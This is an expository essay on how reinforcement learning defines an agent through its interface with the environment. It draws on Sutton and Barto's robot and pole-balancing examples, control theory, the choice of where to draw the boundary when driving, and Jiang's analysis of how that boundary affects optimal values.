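# The agent-environment interface of reinforcement learning as a definition of agency

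## What reinforcement learning means by an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards that depend on the results. Researchers use it to train programs that play board games and control robots and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks. The theory divides a problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. After each action, the environment returns new information and a reward. The two interact only through a fixed set of signals, called the interface.

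The split between agent and environment exists to give learning algorithms a well-posed problem. It also amounts to a very minimal definition of agency, since whatever chooses the actions counts as an agent.

### The loop

The standard account comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook on the field. Time runs in steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives a description of the environment's situation, $S_t$, along with a reward $R_t$ for what it did a step earlier (at step 0 there is nothing yet to reward). It then chooses an action $A_t$. One step later, partly because of that action and partly because of chance, the next pair $R_{t+1}$ and $S_{t+1}$ arrives. The record of the whole exchange looks like this:

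$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

The steps need not match equal stretches of clock time. They can be successive stages of a decision, milliseconds apart or months apart.

Sutton and Barto's running example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and distinguishes two battery levels, high and low. The agent can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the agent receives a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols, so the table uses invented values to make the example run.

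| Charge now | Action | Charge next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

In one short run, the charge is high at step 0. The agent waits, and someone drops off a single can, so $R_1 = 1$. The charge is still high at step 1. The agent searches, finds three cans and drains the battery to low, so $R_2 = 3$. At step 2 it searches again. The battery runs flat and a person carries the robot to its charger, so $R_3 = -3$ and the charge at step 3 is high. The agent searches once more and finds two cans, so $R_4 = 2$.

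The agent in this example is only the part of the robot that receives the charge level and the reward and outputs one of three commands. The arm, gripper, navigation software and battery belong to the environment, because Sutton and Barto place anything the agent cannot change at will outside the agent.

### Return, policy and value

The agent's task is to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

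$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the interaction never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted sum of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At the same $\gamma$, the four rewards above give 1 + 2.7 − 2.43 + 1.458, or about 2.73. If the agent had recharged at step 2 and the rest had gone the same way, the sum would have been about 5.16.

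A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. In the textbook it is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Suppose the robot always searches when its battery is high and always recharges when it is low. Then v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)) and v(low) = 0.9 v(high), which gives about 16.9 for a high battery and 15.3 for a low one. No other policy does better with these numbers. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next reward. On a low battery, searching earns 0 on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3), recharging earns 0 and waiting earns 1, so this agent would wait, and because waiting leaves the battery low, it would wait forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting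 forever on a low battery is worth 10, compared with 15.3 under the first policy. Much of reinforcement learning deals with situations like this, in which the better action brings its reward later.

### States that say enough, and states that don't

The table works because the current charge and the chosen action settle the odds of everything that comes next. A model with this feature is a Markov decision process, or MDP, and a single function describes it completely:

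$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_t = s', R_t = r \mid S_{t-1} = s, A_{t-1} = a\}$$

The feature is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto recommend reading it as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If each rescue damaged the battery a little, "low" would no longer be a Markov state, because a low battery would be more likely to run out after ten rescues than after none. Adding a count of rescues to the state would restore the Markov property.

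Often the agent has no access to such a state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot finding its way around an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Their model, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, keeps the MDP's hidden machinery and adds a set of observations and a function $O(s', a, o)$, the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought the world to state s′. The can-collecting robot would face a POMDP if its battery gauge sometimes showed high on a low battery. A single reading would then be a poor guide. Five searches in a row without a recharge, followed by a reading of "high", ought to make the agent suspicious, and it can only be suspicious if its choice depends on the history, the sequence of its past actions and observations.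 After two steps, for example, the robot's history might be: search, high, search, low.

### The bare definition

Once the history is available, the definition can omit the state. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) builds everything from three short definitions.

- An interface is a pair of countable sets $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O})$, the actions and the observations, with at least two actions and at least one observation.
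- An environment is a function $e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$. It takes a history and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation.
- An agent is a function $\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$. It takes a history and returns a probability distribution over the next action.

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all possible histories, and $\Delta$ denotes the set of probability distributions over whatever follows it. For the robot, $\mathcal{A}$ contains search, wait and recharge. The observations would have to include slightly more than the charge level, because the reward in this version is a function of the latest action and observation, so the agent must also observe the count of cans or the fact of a rescue. Abel and colleagues take no position on whether the reward function is a calculation inside the agent or a special number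 within each observation.

Recent papers use this form or something close to it. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for self-evolving agents, adopts it almost word for word but requires at least two observations. This excludes a blind agent, one that receives the same signal whatever happens, which the 2023 version allows. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which language models act, also uses a function from histories to action probabilities, but includes past rewards in the history. It calls that function the agent's policy and describes the agent as an autonomous decision-making entity, whereas Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

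### What the textbook adds

Sutton and Barto introduce the agent as "the learner and decision maker". The bare definition covers only decision making and does not require learning or a goal. Whether these omissions matter depends on what the definition is for.

The textbook agent seeks to maximise reward, but the bare version requires no goal. It counts every function from histories to action probabilities as an agent, including one that picks among the robot's three commands by rolling a die and one that reliably runs the battery flat. A goal enters only when Abel and colleagues define the reinforcement learning problem, which consists of an environment, a measure of performance and a set of candidate agents. Solving it means finding the candidate that scores highest, which they describe as a problem facing the agent's designer. The goal therefore belongs to the person who selects the agent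 rather than to the agent itself. This is harmless for proving theorems, but it is a loss in an account of agency, because many people would have named having a goal as the first feature of an agent.

Where learning fits is less clear. In the textbook, learning is whatever changes the policy in response to experience, so the agent and the policy have to be different things. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, likewise describes an agent as a concrete instance of a learning algorithm, running in an environment with particular parameters and particular randomness. The bare definition also covers learners, however. A robot that has run flat three times and now recharges whenever the gauge shows low is responding differently to the same reading, but its history is longer, so one unchanging function can cover both the early and the late behaviour.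 *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) shows how this works for agents with finite memory. It combines parameters, memory and update rules into one internal state, so that learning is one of the ways that state changes. Its examples include DQN and MuZero, two well-known game-playing programs.

Functions that learn can be told apart from those that don't only after choosing a set of agents to describe them with. The 2023 paper on continual learning proves that any agent, in any environment, can be described as switching among the members of some set of agents that doesn't include it, and that there are infinitely many such sets. It treats this switching as the behavioural mark of learning. For example, suppose one agent waits on even steps and searches on odd ones, and a second does the reverse. A robot that always waits can be described as switching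 between these two agents at every step, so by this description it never stops learning, even though its action never changes.

Nobody would call that learning, and fixing the set of policies in advance solves the problem. Suppose the set contains every policy that depends only on the current charge. The always-waiting robot then follows one policy in the set and never needs to switch, while a robot that stops gambling after three rescues does switch, so "learning" has its ordinary meaning again. But someone had to choose the set, and the choice can't be derived from the robot's behaviour. Whether a system meets the textbook's extra condition therefore depends partly on that choice, at least for anyone who knows the system only by what it does.

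### A role, with no conditions on who fills it

In reinforcement learning, "agent" names a role, much as "buyer" does. A person or a pension fund can be a buyer, and the same fund can be the seller in its next contract. Neither role depends on the party's internal makeup. Similarly, under the bare definition, a lookup table, a neural network and a clerk with a rulebook are the same agent if they give the same action probabilities after every history. Abel, Barreto and colleagues say that this view ignores all the mechanisms that might produce the behaviour. It doesn't require a body, consciousness or any particular inner structure.

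The textbook definition is nearly as permissive. Actions can range from setting the voltages on a robot arm's motors to deciding to go to graduate school, and states can range from raw sensor readings to the condition of having just been surprised. One machine can contain several agents, and one agent's decisions can form part of the state another faces.

This lets a single theory cover many different cases. But the theory identifies the agent only after someone has specified the interface, so it offers little help in deciding whether a given object is an agent at all. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from that question in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They describe agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they argue that any measurement of it is relative to a frame of prior choices.

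### The clauses

Thin as it is, the definition makes commitments, and each can fail separately. Some belong only to the textbook version.

- Control fixes the boundary. Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily is environment, and in the case of a driver that leaves open whether the actions are turns of the steering wheel or twitches of muscle.
- A scalar reward fixes the goal. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis holds that one number per step, summed over time, is enough to express any purpose.
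- The agent acts on a state. In an MDP that state contains all that matters, while a single frame of a video game may hide which way the ball is moving.
- The two sides take turns. Kaelbling and colleagues call the interaction synchronous, and a synchronous world stands still while the agent makes up its mind. A real robot's world keeps moving.
- Everything else is environment, other agents included. A second robot collecting cans in the same office would be part of the function p, which has no provision for a part of the environment that is itself learning.
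- Agent and world are separate. The functions λ and e exchange signals and nothing else, so no event in the environment can alter λ itself. A program running on a computer that it can also modify has no such protection.
- The agent learns from the consequences of its actions. This one comes from the textbook alone, and it decides whether a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a fixed body of writing qualifies as an agent.

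## Balancing a pole: from controller and plant to agent and environment

Most of the agent-environment interface is older than reinforcement learning. Control engineers already split their problems into a controller, the system it controls (the plant), and a control signal that the controller sends to the plant. Pole balancing, a problem that both fields worked on, shows how this became the split between agent and environment. A cart moves along a short track with a pole hinged upright on top, and the pole falls unless something keeps pushing the cart back underneath it.

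### The engineer's version

An engineer can design a controller on paper, before the cart moves, by starting from equations. Four numbers describe the cart and pole: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. Given these numbers, the masses, the length of the pole and the force on the cart, the engineer can use mechanics to predict the same four numbers a fraction of a second later. The engineer then defines a penalty, typically a weighted sum of squares that rises as the pole leans, the cart strays or the force grows, and looks for the control rule that keeps the total penalty lowest.

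The method for finding such rules dates from the mid-1950s, according to the history in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Richard Bellman and others assigned each state a number, the lowest total cost achievable from there. The best control minimises the cost of the present step plus the next state's number. Bellman called the method dynamic programming. In 1957 he introduced the Markovian decision process, the version in which chance affects the next state, and in 1960 Ronald Howard added policy iteration, a second way of solving it.

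A plant with one variable is enough to show both methods. Let x be the distance from a target and u the control. The next state is x′ = x + u, and each step has a cost of x² + u², which penalises both error and effort. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end. With one step left, any control adds to the cost and takes effect too late to reduce it, so the best u is 0. With two steps left, the engineer minimises x² + u² + (x + u)², which gives u = −0.5x. Continuing in this way gives the following table.

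| Steps left | Best control | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x² |
| 2 | −0.5x | 1.5x² |
| 3 | −0.6x | 1.6x² |
| 4 | −0.615x | 1.615x² |
| no limit | −0.618x | 1.618x² |

The last row comes from requiring that the cost have the same form, Px², before and after a step:

$$P x^2 = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2 \,\right]$$

The minimum lies at u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the control is −0.618x. Starting from x = 10, this rule gives a total cost of 161.8. Cancelling the whole error at once gives 200, and doing nothing adds 100 at every step forever.

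Howard's method starts from a complete rule and improves it. Suppose the engineer begins with u = −x, which has a total cost of 2x². If that rule will apply from the next step onwards, the best control for the present step is −0.667x. Using −0.667x at every step reduces the total cost to 1.625x², and a second round of improvement gives −0.619x, which is very close to the optimum.

### The same problem in new words

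To turn this into reinforcement learning, call x the state and u the action, and let the reward be −(x² + u²). The function p from the previous section puts probability 1 on the next state x + u. With a discount factor of 1, the return is the total cost with its sign reversed, and the equation for the best achievable value is

$$v_*(x) = \max_u \left[\, -(x^2 + u^2) + v_*(x+u) \,\right]$$

Its solution is v\*(x) = −1.618x², and the best policy is u = −0.618x. Apart from the reversed sign, the mathematics is unchanged as long as the discount factor is 1. At 0.9, later errors count for less and the best policy becomes roughly u = −0.588x.

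In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto acknowledge that an engineer would call the agent a controller, the environment a plant and the action a control signal. The only reason they give for preferring their own terms is that these "are meaningful to a wider audience." *Introduction*, the first chapter of their book, formalises reinforcement learning as "the optimal control of incompletely-known Markov decision processes". They also count all work on optimal control as, in a sense, reinforcement learning, though they concede that this feels a little unnatural because nearly all the conventional methods need complete knowledge of the plant.

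### A learner without a model

The main difference lies in the term "incompletely-known," which pole balancing illustrates. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained a machine to balance a pole by having it imitate a teacher who already could. BOXES, the program Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described in 1968, had neither equations for the cart nor a teacher's examples of correct pushes. As Sutton and Barto describe it, the program's only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

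Michie had earlier built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, and had adjusted the beads inside after every game. BOXES worked similarly. It divided the range of each of the four measurements into intervals, and each combination of intervals formed a box, which gave the program its name. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, and it chose the push with the better record. After 600 trials, each of which ran until a failure or a time limit, it could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps.

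It is hard to tell which pushes caused a failure, because a failure follows a long run of them and most may have been fine. Marvin Minsky had named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. BOXES handled it crudely, by putting most of the blame on the latest pushes. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) improved on this by splitting the learner into two simple units loosely modelled on neurons, one to choose the pushes and one to evaluate how well the balancing was going.

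Their partition had three intervals for the cart's position, three for its speed, six for the pole's angle and three for the angle's rate of change, which makes 162 boxes. A trial ended when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Fifty times per simulated second, the learner received the number of the current box and a signal r, which was −1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and then pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. Pole angles of 2 and 5 degrees could belong to the same box, so the learner had only partial information about the plant's state.

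The unit that chose pushes kept one weight per box, and the sign of that weight, plus some random noise, decided the direction. The noise made the learner try both directions. The judging unit, which Barto and his co-authors called the adaptive critic, kept a forecast p for each box of how much failure lay ahead. After each step it computed

$$\hat r_t = r_t + \gamma\, p_t - p_{t-1}$$

and both units used the result to adjust their weights, with the largest changes going to the boxes visited most recently. Take γ = 0.95, and suppose a push moves the cart from a box with a forecast of −0.5 to one with a forecast of −0.2. No failure has occurred, so r is 0, but the formula gives −0.19 + 0.5 = 0.31 and the push becomes more likely next time. If the pole falls from a box whose forecast was already −1, the result is 0, since p counts as 0 after a failure. The critic had already predicted that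 fall, and the blame had gone to earlier pushes.

Before its hundredth trial, this learner could balance the pole for more than 60,000 steps, or about twenty simulated minutes. BOXES needed 600 trials, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate simulations. The learner also had more help than the phrase "without a model" suggests. Its designers chose the boundaries between boxes and made the divisions finest near the upright position, the region that matters most for balancing.

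Barto and colleagues used the cart and pole mainly as an example. They argued that a single unit inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as hard as balancing the pole. For that unit, the rest of the network is part of the plant. The later definition of an agent also applies to systems of any size.

Barto, Sutton and Watkins later pointed out that Bellman's dynamic programming can solve tasks with delayed consequences if an accurate model exists, and showed that an algorithm much like the critic fits the same framework. The critic's forecast estimates the number Bellman attached to each state, but the critic learns it from falls rather than by solving equations.

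### What came with the words

Engineers had dealt with unknown plants before, under the name of adaptive control. A common approach is to estimate the plant's equations from data and then design a controller for the estimated plant. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), addressing engineers at the American Control Conference, presented reinforcement learning as a direct alternative that skips the equations. Their main example was Q-learning, Chris Watkins's method from 1989, which estimates the value of each action in each state. In the one-variable problem, the total cost of applying any control u now and the best control afterwards is

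$$q(x,u) = x^2 + u^2 + 1.618\,(x+u)^2 = 2.618x^2 + 3.236xu + 2.618u^2$$

Anyone who has the three coefficients on the right can find the best control, u = −0.618x, without knowing the equation x′ = x + u. A learner can estimate the coefficients from a record of states, controls, costs and next states, provided it tries enough different controls. This is still optimal control, but the knowledge of the plant is now in the value estimates.

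Trial-and-error learning has a separate history. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that animals repeat responses that bring satisfaction and drop those that bring discomfort. Minsky built an analogue machine based on a similar idea and described it in his 1954 dissertation. By the 1970s, most researchers had turned to learning from labelled examples, and Harry Klopf objected that this approach left out the drive to push the environment towards desired ends and away from undesired ones. Sutton and Barto credit Klopf more than anyone with reviving trial-and-error learning in artificial intelligence. Their phrase "complete, interactive, goal-seeking agent" in *Introduction* sounds much closer to Klopf's thinking than to Bellman's.

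The two lines of research met more than once. In 1977 Ian Witten published an adaptive controller for Markov decision processes that used what appears to be the first learning rule of the kind the critic uses. Sutton and Barto found it only in 1981, while finishing their own version. They date the full integration of dynamic programming and learning to Watkins's work in 1989, over thirty years after Bellman's. One likely reason they give for the delay is that dynamic programming computes backwards from the end, while learning has to proceed forwards in time.

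The role of the cost function also changes in reinforcement learning. In the engineer's version, it is a formula that the engineer can evaluate for any state, including states the plant never reaches. The finished controller, u = −0.618x, takes only x as input. A reinforcement learner receives a number at each step and learns only about what has happened to it. This number adds a third signal to the interface, alongside the control and the measurements.

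Someone still has to choose the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two options for the pole: +1 for every step without a failure, or −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise, with discounting. Under the second, with γ = 0.95 and later failures ignored, a fall at the tenth step gives a return of about −0.63, while a fall at the hundredth gives about −0.006. Both options favour keeping the pole up, and both are engineering decisions in the same sense as the weights in a quadratic cost. But the standard diagram shows the reward coming from the environment and leaves out the engineer who chose it. Sutton and Barto have a reason for placing the reward outside the agent, and it matters most for their claim that rewards can express any goal.

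Sutton later extended the renaming beyond engineering. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), he proposed that psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share one model of the decision maker under different names. In this model, the decision maker has inputs, outputs and a goal. It also has four internal components, which handle perception, choose actions, evaluate how things are going and model the world. He argued for a neutral vocabulary that all five fields could use.

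A control theorist could accept much of this as translation, which also works in the other direction. *Adaptation and Learning* (Larsson, 1993), an essay for a course in adaptive control at Lund, interprets BOXES and several game-playing programs in control terms. A stronger objection is that control theorists want more from a controller than a low cost. Above all, they want stability, meaning roughly that errors die out instead of growing.

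A good return doesn't guarantee stability. Suppose the plant doubles its error at every step when left alone, so that x′ = 2x + u, and the cost is as before. With a discount factor of 0.2, the policy with the highest return is again about −0.618x, but now the error grows by 38% at every step. In this example the problem disappears once the discount factor exceeds one third, and practitioners normally use values close to 1. Still, an engineer would want a proof of stability before switching the machine on, and the interface doesn't require one. The 1983 learner found out what worked by dropping the pole, which does no damage in a simulation.

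The renaming makes agency awkward to define, because every fixed controller is an agent under the bare definition. The textbook's requirement of learning excludes fixed controllers and admits the 1983 learner. But if someone freezes that learner's weights after the hundredth trial, it becomes a fixed table giving the probability of pushing left or right in each of 162 boxes. It no longer learns, but it balances the pole as well as it did before, and an engineer would call it a controller.

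## Driving a car: drawing the boundary at the limit of control

The designers of the pole-balancing learner chose its two possible actions in advance, but a driver has no such predefined list. A driver tenses muscles, turns the wheel, makes the tyres push against the road and travels to work, all at the same time, and any of these could count as the driver's action. Reinforcement learning has a rule for deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins, and Sutton and Barto use driving as an exercise in applying it.

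### The control rule

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes the can-collecting robot's arm and battery, other robots' motors and sensors, and a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, so the boundary usually lies well inside the body. If a driver's foot goes numb, the agent has to cope with it as it would with ice on the road.

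The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it, and a car's brakes belong to the environment even if the driver has memorised its braking distances. The agent doesn't need to understand its own workings either. Drivers decide when to brake, though few could explain how they judge it.

Sutton and Barto also place the reward outside the agent, even though an animal or robot presumably computes it somewhere in its body. They do so because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. For example, a driver who could choose to be equally satisfied wherever the car ended up would have no reason to steer it to the office.

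Roboticists sometimes use the word "agent" differently. Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations*, give a learning program information about the robot's visible shape and add a term to its training objective that uses this information. In simulations with five robots and 18 tasks, their method outperformed leading alternatives that also learned without a model. Their "agent" includes the arm and gripper, which the control rule assigns to the environment. The two usages are compatible, because knowing which pixels show the arm is useful whether or not the arm moves as commanded.

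### Four cuts through the same drive

The driving exercise lists four places to draw the boundary, and the reader has to decide whether one is fundamentally preferable or the choice is free. The observations below are one reasonable way to complete each case.

| Actions | Observations | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle twitches | Sight, balance, the feel of the limbs | The driver's body, the car, the road |
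| Pedal and wheel movements | The view ahead, speed, engine noise | The car, the road, other traffic |
| Tyre torques | Wheel speeds, slip, the car's rotation | The tyres' grip, the car's motion, the road |
| Choices of where to drive | Time of day, fuel, traffic reports | Everything involved in getting there |

If its actions were muscle twitches, the agent could learn anything a human body can do in a car, including waving another driver through. But it would have to learn to use an arm before it could learn to steer, and random twitches would almost never turn the wheel usefully.

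Drawing the boundary at the pedals and wheel suits a learner that already has working limbs, or software wired to the controls. Even random actions move the car, so the learner gets informative feedback from the start. But the skill is partly specific to one vehicle, and a car with a stiffer brake is a new environment.

If the agent's actions are tyre torques, much of that difference between cars disappears. Similar forces on the road produce similar motion however the pedals feel, so what the agent learns should transfer more easily. But it has to coordinate several torques within fractions of a second, using measurements of slip, which human senses can only roughly estimate.

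The choice of destination is the easiest to learn about. A few weeks of trips may be enough to find out which supermarket has free parking. But an agent that only chooses destinations can't learn to drive better, because steering and braking are part of its environment. If the car skids on the same bend every morning, the agent can only respond by choosing a different destination.

Where the designer draws the boundary also affects how heavily a delayed reward is discounted. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes and the only reward comes on arrival. An agent that adjusts the pedals and wheel ten times a second makes 12,000 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the reward's weight at the first decision is less than $10^{-52}$, so the agent has practically no reason to arrive. For the reward to keep half its weight, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99994. An agent that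 makes one decision per trip doesn't have this problem. A designer who moves the boundary may therefore have to change the discount factor too, or the agent will pursue a different goal.

Two other examples in the same chapter show the trade-off. For a robot arm that must move quickly and smoothly, Sutton and Barto let the agent set the motor voltages and give it up-to-date readings of the joints. For a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces chemicals, the agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates, which lower-level controllers try to reach. Sutton and Barto describe such choices as "more art than science".

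### Agents inside a car's environment

Several of these boundaries can exist in one machine at once, because one agent's decisions can be part of another's state. In a self-driving car, a navigator agent might choose "take the next exit", and a pilot agent would receive that instruction as part of its state, along with the speed and the camera image. The pilot is itself part of the navigator's environment.

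This makes the navigator's world depend on the pilot's skill. Suppose a tight exit saves ten minutes if the pilot makes it and loses fifteen if the pilot misses it, while an easier route always saves two. If the pilot makes the exit 60% of the time, trying it saves an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 minutes, so the navigator should choose the easier route. Once the pilot succeeds 95% of the time, trying the exit saves 8.75 minutes on average, so the navigator should choose it instead. The pilot is part of the navigator's environment, so its learning changes the navigator's transition probabilities even though the roads are the same.

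### The command and the movement

Under the control rule, the action is the agent's command, and whatever turns that command into movement is part of the environment. This is true even when the machine does something other than what the agent chose.

Suppose a car taking a bend scores one point per degree of steering up to 5 degrees, but at any larger angle it hits the kerb and scores −20. The steering motor is imprecise, so the wheels are equally likely to end up one degree short of the command, exactly on it or one degree past it. A command of 5 degrees then scores (4 + 5 − 20)/3, or about −3.7 on average, while a command of 4 scores (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. The best command is therefore 4 degrees, even though the wheels would score most at 5.

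Now suppose the designer puts the motor inside the agent and records the steering angle as the action. The learner correctly finds that 5 degrees is worth 5 points, commands 5 degrees and hits the kerb a third of the time. The designer's mistake was to treat the steering angle as the agent's choice when the agent could only try to achieve it.

Clipping is less dangerous. If the wheels can't turn beyond 30 degrees, commands of 35 and 50 degrees produce the same movement and so have the same value. The learner just gets no information about which way to adjust a command that is already too large.

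### One camera and two optimal values

Placing the boundary on the input side raises a subtler problem. Programs that learn to play Atari games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that this step can count as part of either the environment or the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal value function generally differs.

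For example, a car reaches a fork where a temporary sign points left or right with equal probability. Taking the lane that matches the sign earns a reward of 1, and taking the other lane earns 0. The camera blurs the image so badly that the two signs look the same.

| | Blur belongs to the agent | Blur belongs to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the boundary | The sharp sign | The same smudge every time |
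| Value of the left lane | 1 if the sign points left, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal policy | Follow the sign | Either lane |
| Optimal value | 1 | 0.5 |

The physical car is the same in both columns, and it earns 0.5 on average as long as the blur remains. Jiang notes that the expected return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. The boundary changes which designs count when finding the optimum. If the blur is part of the agent and open to redesign, a better camera program can raise the best value to 1, whereas the best value stays at 0.5 if the blur is part of the environment, because the agent can't change it.

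Jiang also describes an extreme version, which he calls boundary 0 and credits to Ng and Jordan. In this version, the outcomes of all random events are fixed before the trip begins and form a hidden part of the initial state, so everything that follows is deterministic. The optimal agent for this boundary would know in advance which traffic lights would be red and would predict every coin toss correctly. Any reinforcement learning problem can be put in this form, and some learning methods work especially well in deterministic worlds. But those methods don't solve the original problem, because the values they are designed to find can't be reached by an agent without that foreknowledge.

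The mismatch can make learning by example fail. Suppose the car can reach the fork by a north road, where the sign points left nine times in ten, or by a south road, where it points left half the time. A learner with the blurred camera should go north and turn left, which earns 0.9 on average. An expert who can read the sign earns 1 on either road, so an optimal expert may take the south road every day. A learner that copies this expert goes south and picks a lane at random, earning 0.5 on average. Seeing the expert's returns doesn't help the learner choose a road, because they equal 1 on both. This example simplifies a construction by Jiang, who concludes that demonstrations by an optimal policy can be completely useless to a learner that receives less information.

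### What Jiang's analysis rescues

Boundary dependence also affects the theorems that promise good performance. Jiang's main case is fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of actions from a batch of recorded experience and is a forerunner of the game-playing program DQN. A typical guarantee for the one-step version of the problem is

$$v^{\hat\pi} \ge v^\star - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

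Here $v^{\hat\pi}$ is the learned policy's expected return and $v^\star$ is the optimal expected return. C is smallest when the data cover the actions well. ε is the error left over from fitting, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the squared error of the best value function the learner can represent.

Jiang tests this on a problem with a single action, which earns 1 in one situation and 0 in another, equally likely situation. The learner can represent only one value function, which predicts 0.5 everywhere. If the environment merges the two situations, that prediction is right and the theorem guarantees 0.5 (C is 1 and ε is 0). If the environment presents them separately and the learner merges them, the prediction is off by 0.5 each time, so the squared error is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. The learner receives 0.5 on average in both versions, since it has no other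 action.

Jiang's remedy is to require that the average prediction match the average reward, across all the mixtures of situations that the learner's candidate policies can produce, rather than that predictions be right in every state. A further condition ensures that least-squares fitting finds such a function. A constant prediction of 0.5 meets these conditions in both versions, so both get a guarantee of 0.5. Jiang then proves a similar result for fitted Q-iteration over many steps.

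The analysis therefore recovers a guarantee about the learned policy's performance. It also replaces an assumption that nobody can verify from ordinary data with conditions that can be checked in principle, though checking them in full takes substantial resources. The guarantee is relative to the policy derived from a valid function among the learner's candidates. The optimal policy and optimal value in the usual sense still depend on the boundary, so the physical system still has no single optimal value function. Jiang doesn't want to abandon boundary-dependent analysis, which is mathematically easier.

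### Whether the agent controls itself

The control rule seems to settle the case of the blurred camera. If the agent can't alter the blurring program, the blur is part of the environment and the optimal value is 0.5. The answer is less clear when the blur comes from the early layers of a neural network, because training changes those layers. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's observation that the boundary could plausibly enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.

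A learning program can't set its own weights to arbitrary values, because training changes them by a fixed formula in response to data. On a strict reading of the control test, the weights are therefore part of the environment. But the agent can't change the formula either, so that is also environment, and soon nothing is left inside the agent to do the choosing. The more natural reading keeps the weights in the agent because they produce its choices, but that is a different test from whether the agent can change them.

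In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup question the assumption that the agent receives a ready-made state. They treat constructing the state as a substantial part of intelligent behaviour and propose coherence, a close coupling between agent and environment, as a second principle besides reward. For the car, processing the camera image would then be part of the problem from the beginning.

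### Absolute control and circularity

The output side has a similar difficulty. Sutton and Barto describe the boundary as the limit of the agent's "absolute control". A driver doesn't have absolute control over the tyres, because the road may be icy, or over the pedals, because a leg may cramp. Even a muscle can fail to respond to a nerve. The agent has absolute control only over its own output, and this is true by definition, because the theory calls that output the action.

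All four boundaries therefore satisfy the rule, provided that the actions are commands. The agent can always command a twitch, a pedal position, a torque or a destination, and the environment determines what follows. So the rule can't be used to choose among the boundaries. It assigns everything else to one side or the other only after somebody has listed the actions, which makes it circular as an account of what an agent is.

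Baltieri makes a related complaint in lecture slides, joking that reinforcement learning doesn't explain agency because it leaves other concepts undefined. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the field has a standard model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed model of the agent. It argues that Q-learning can't serve as that model because it is just one instance of an agent. It cites Anna Harutyunyan's essay *What is an agent?* (2020) for the source of this gap.

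### A boundary that moves with skill

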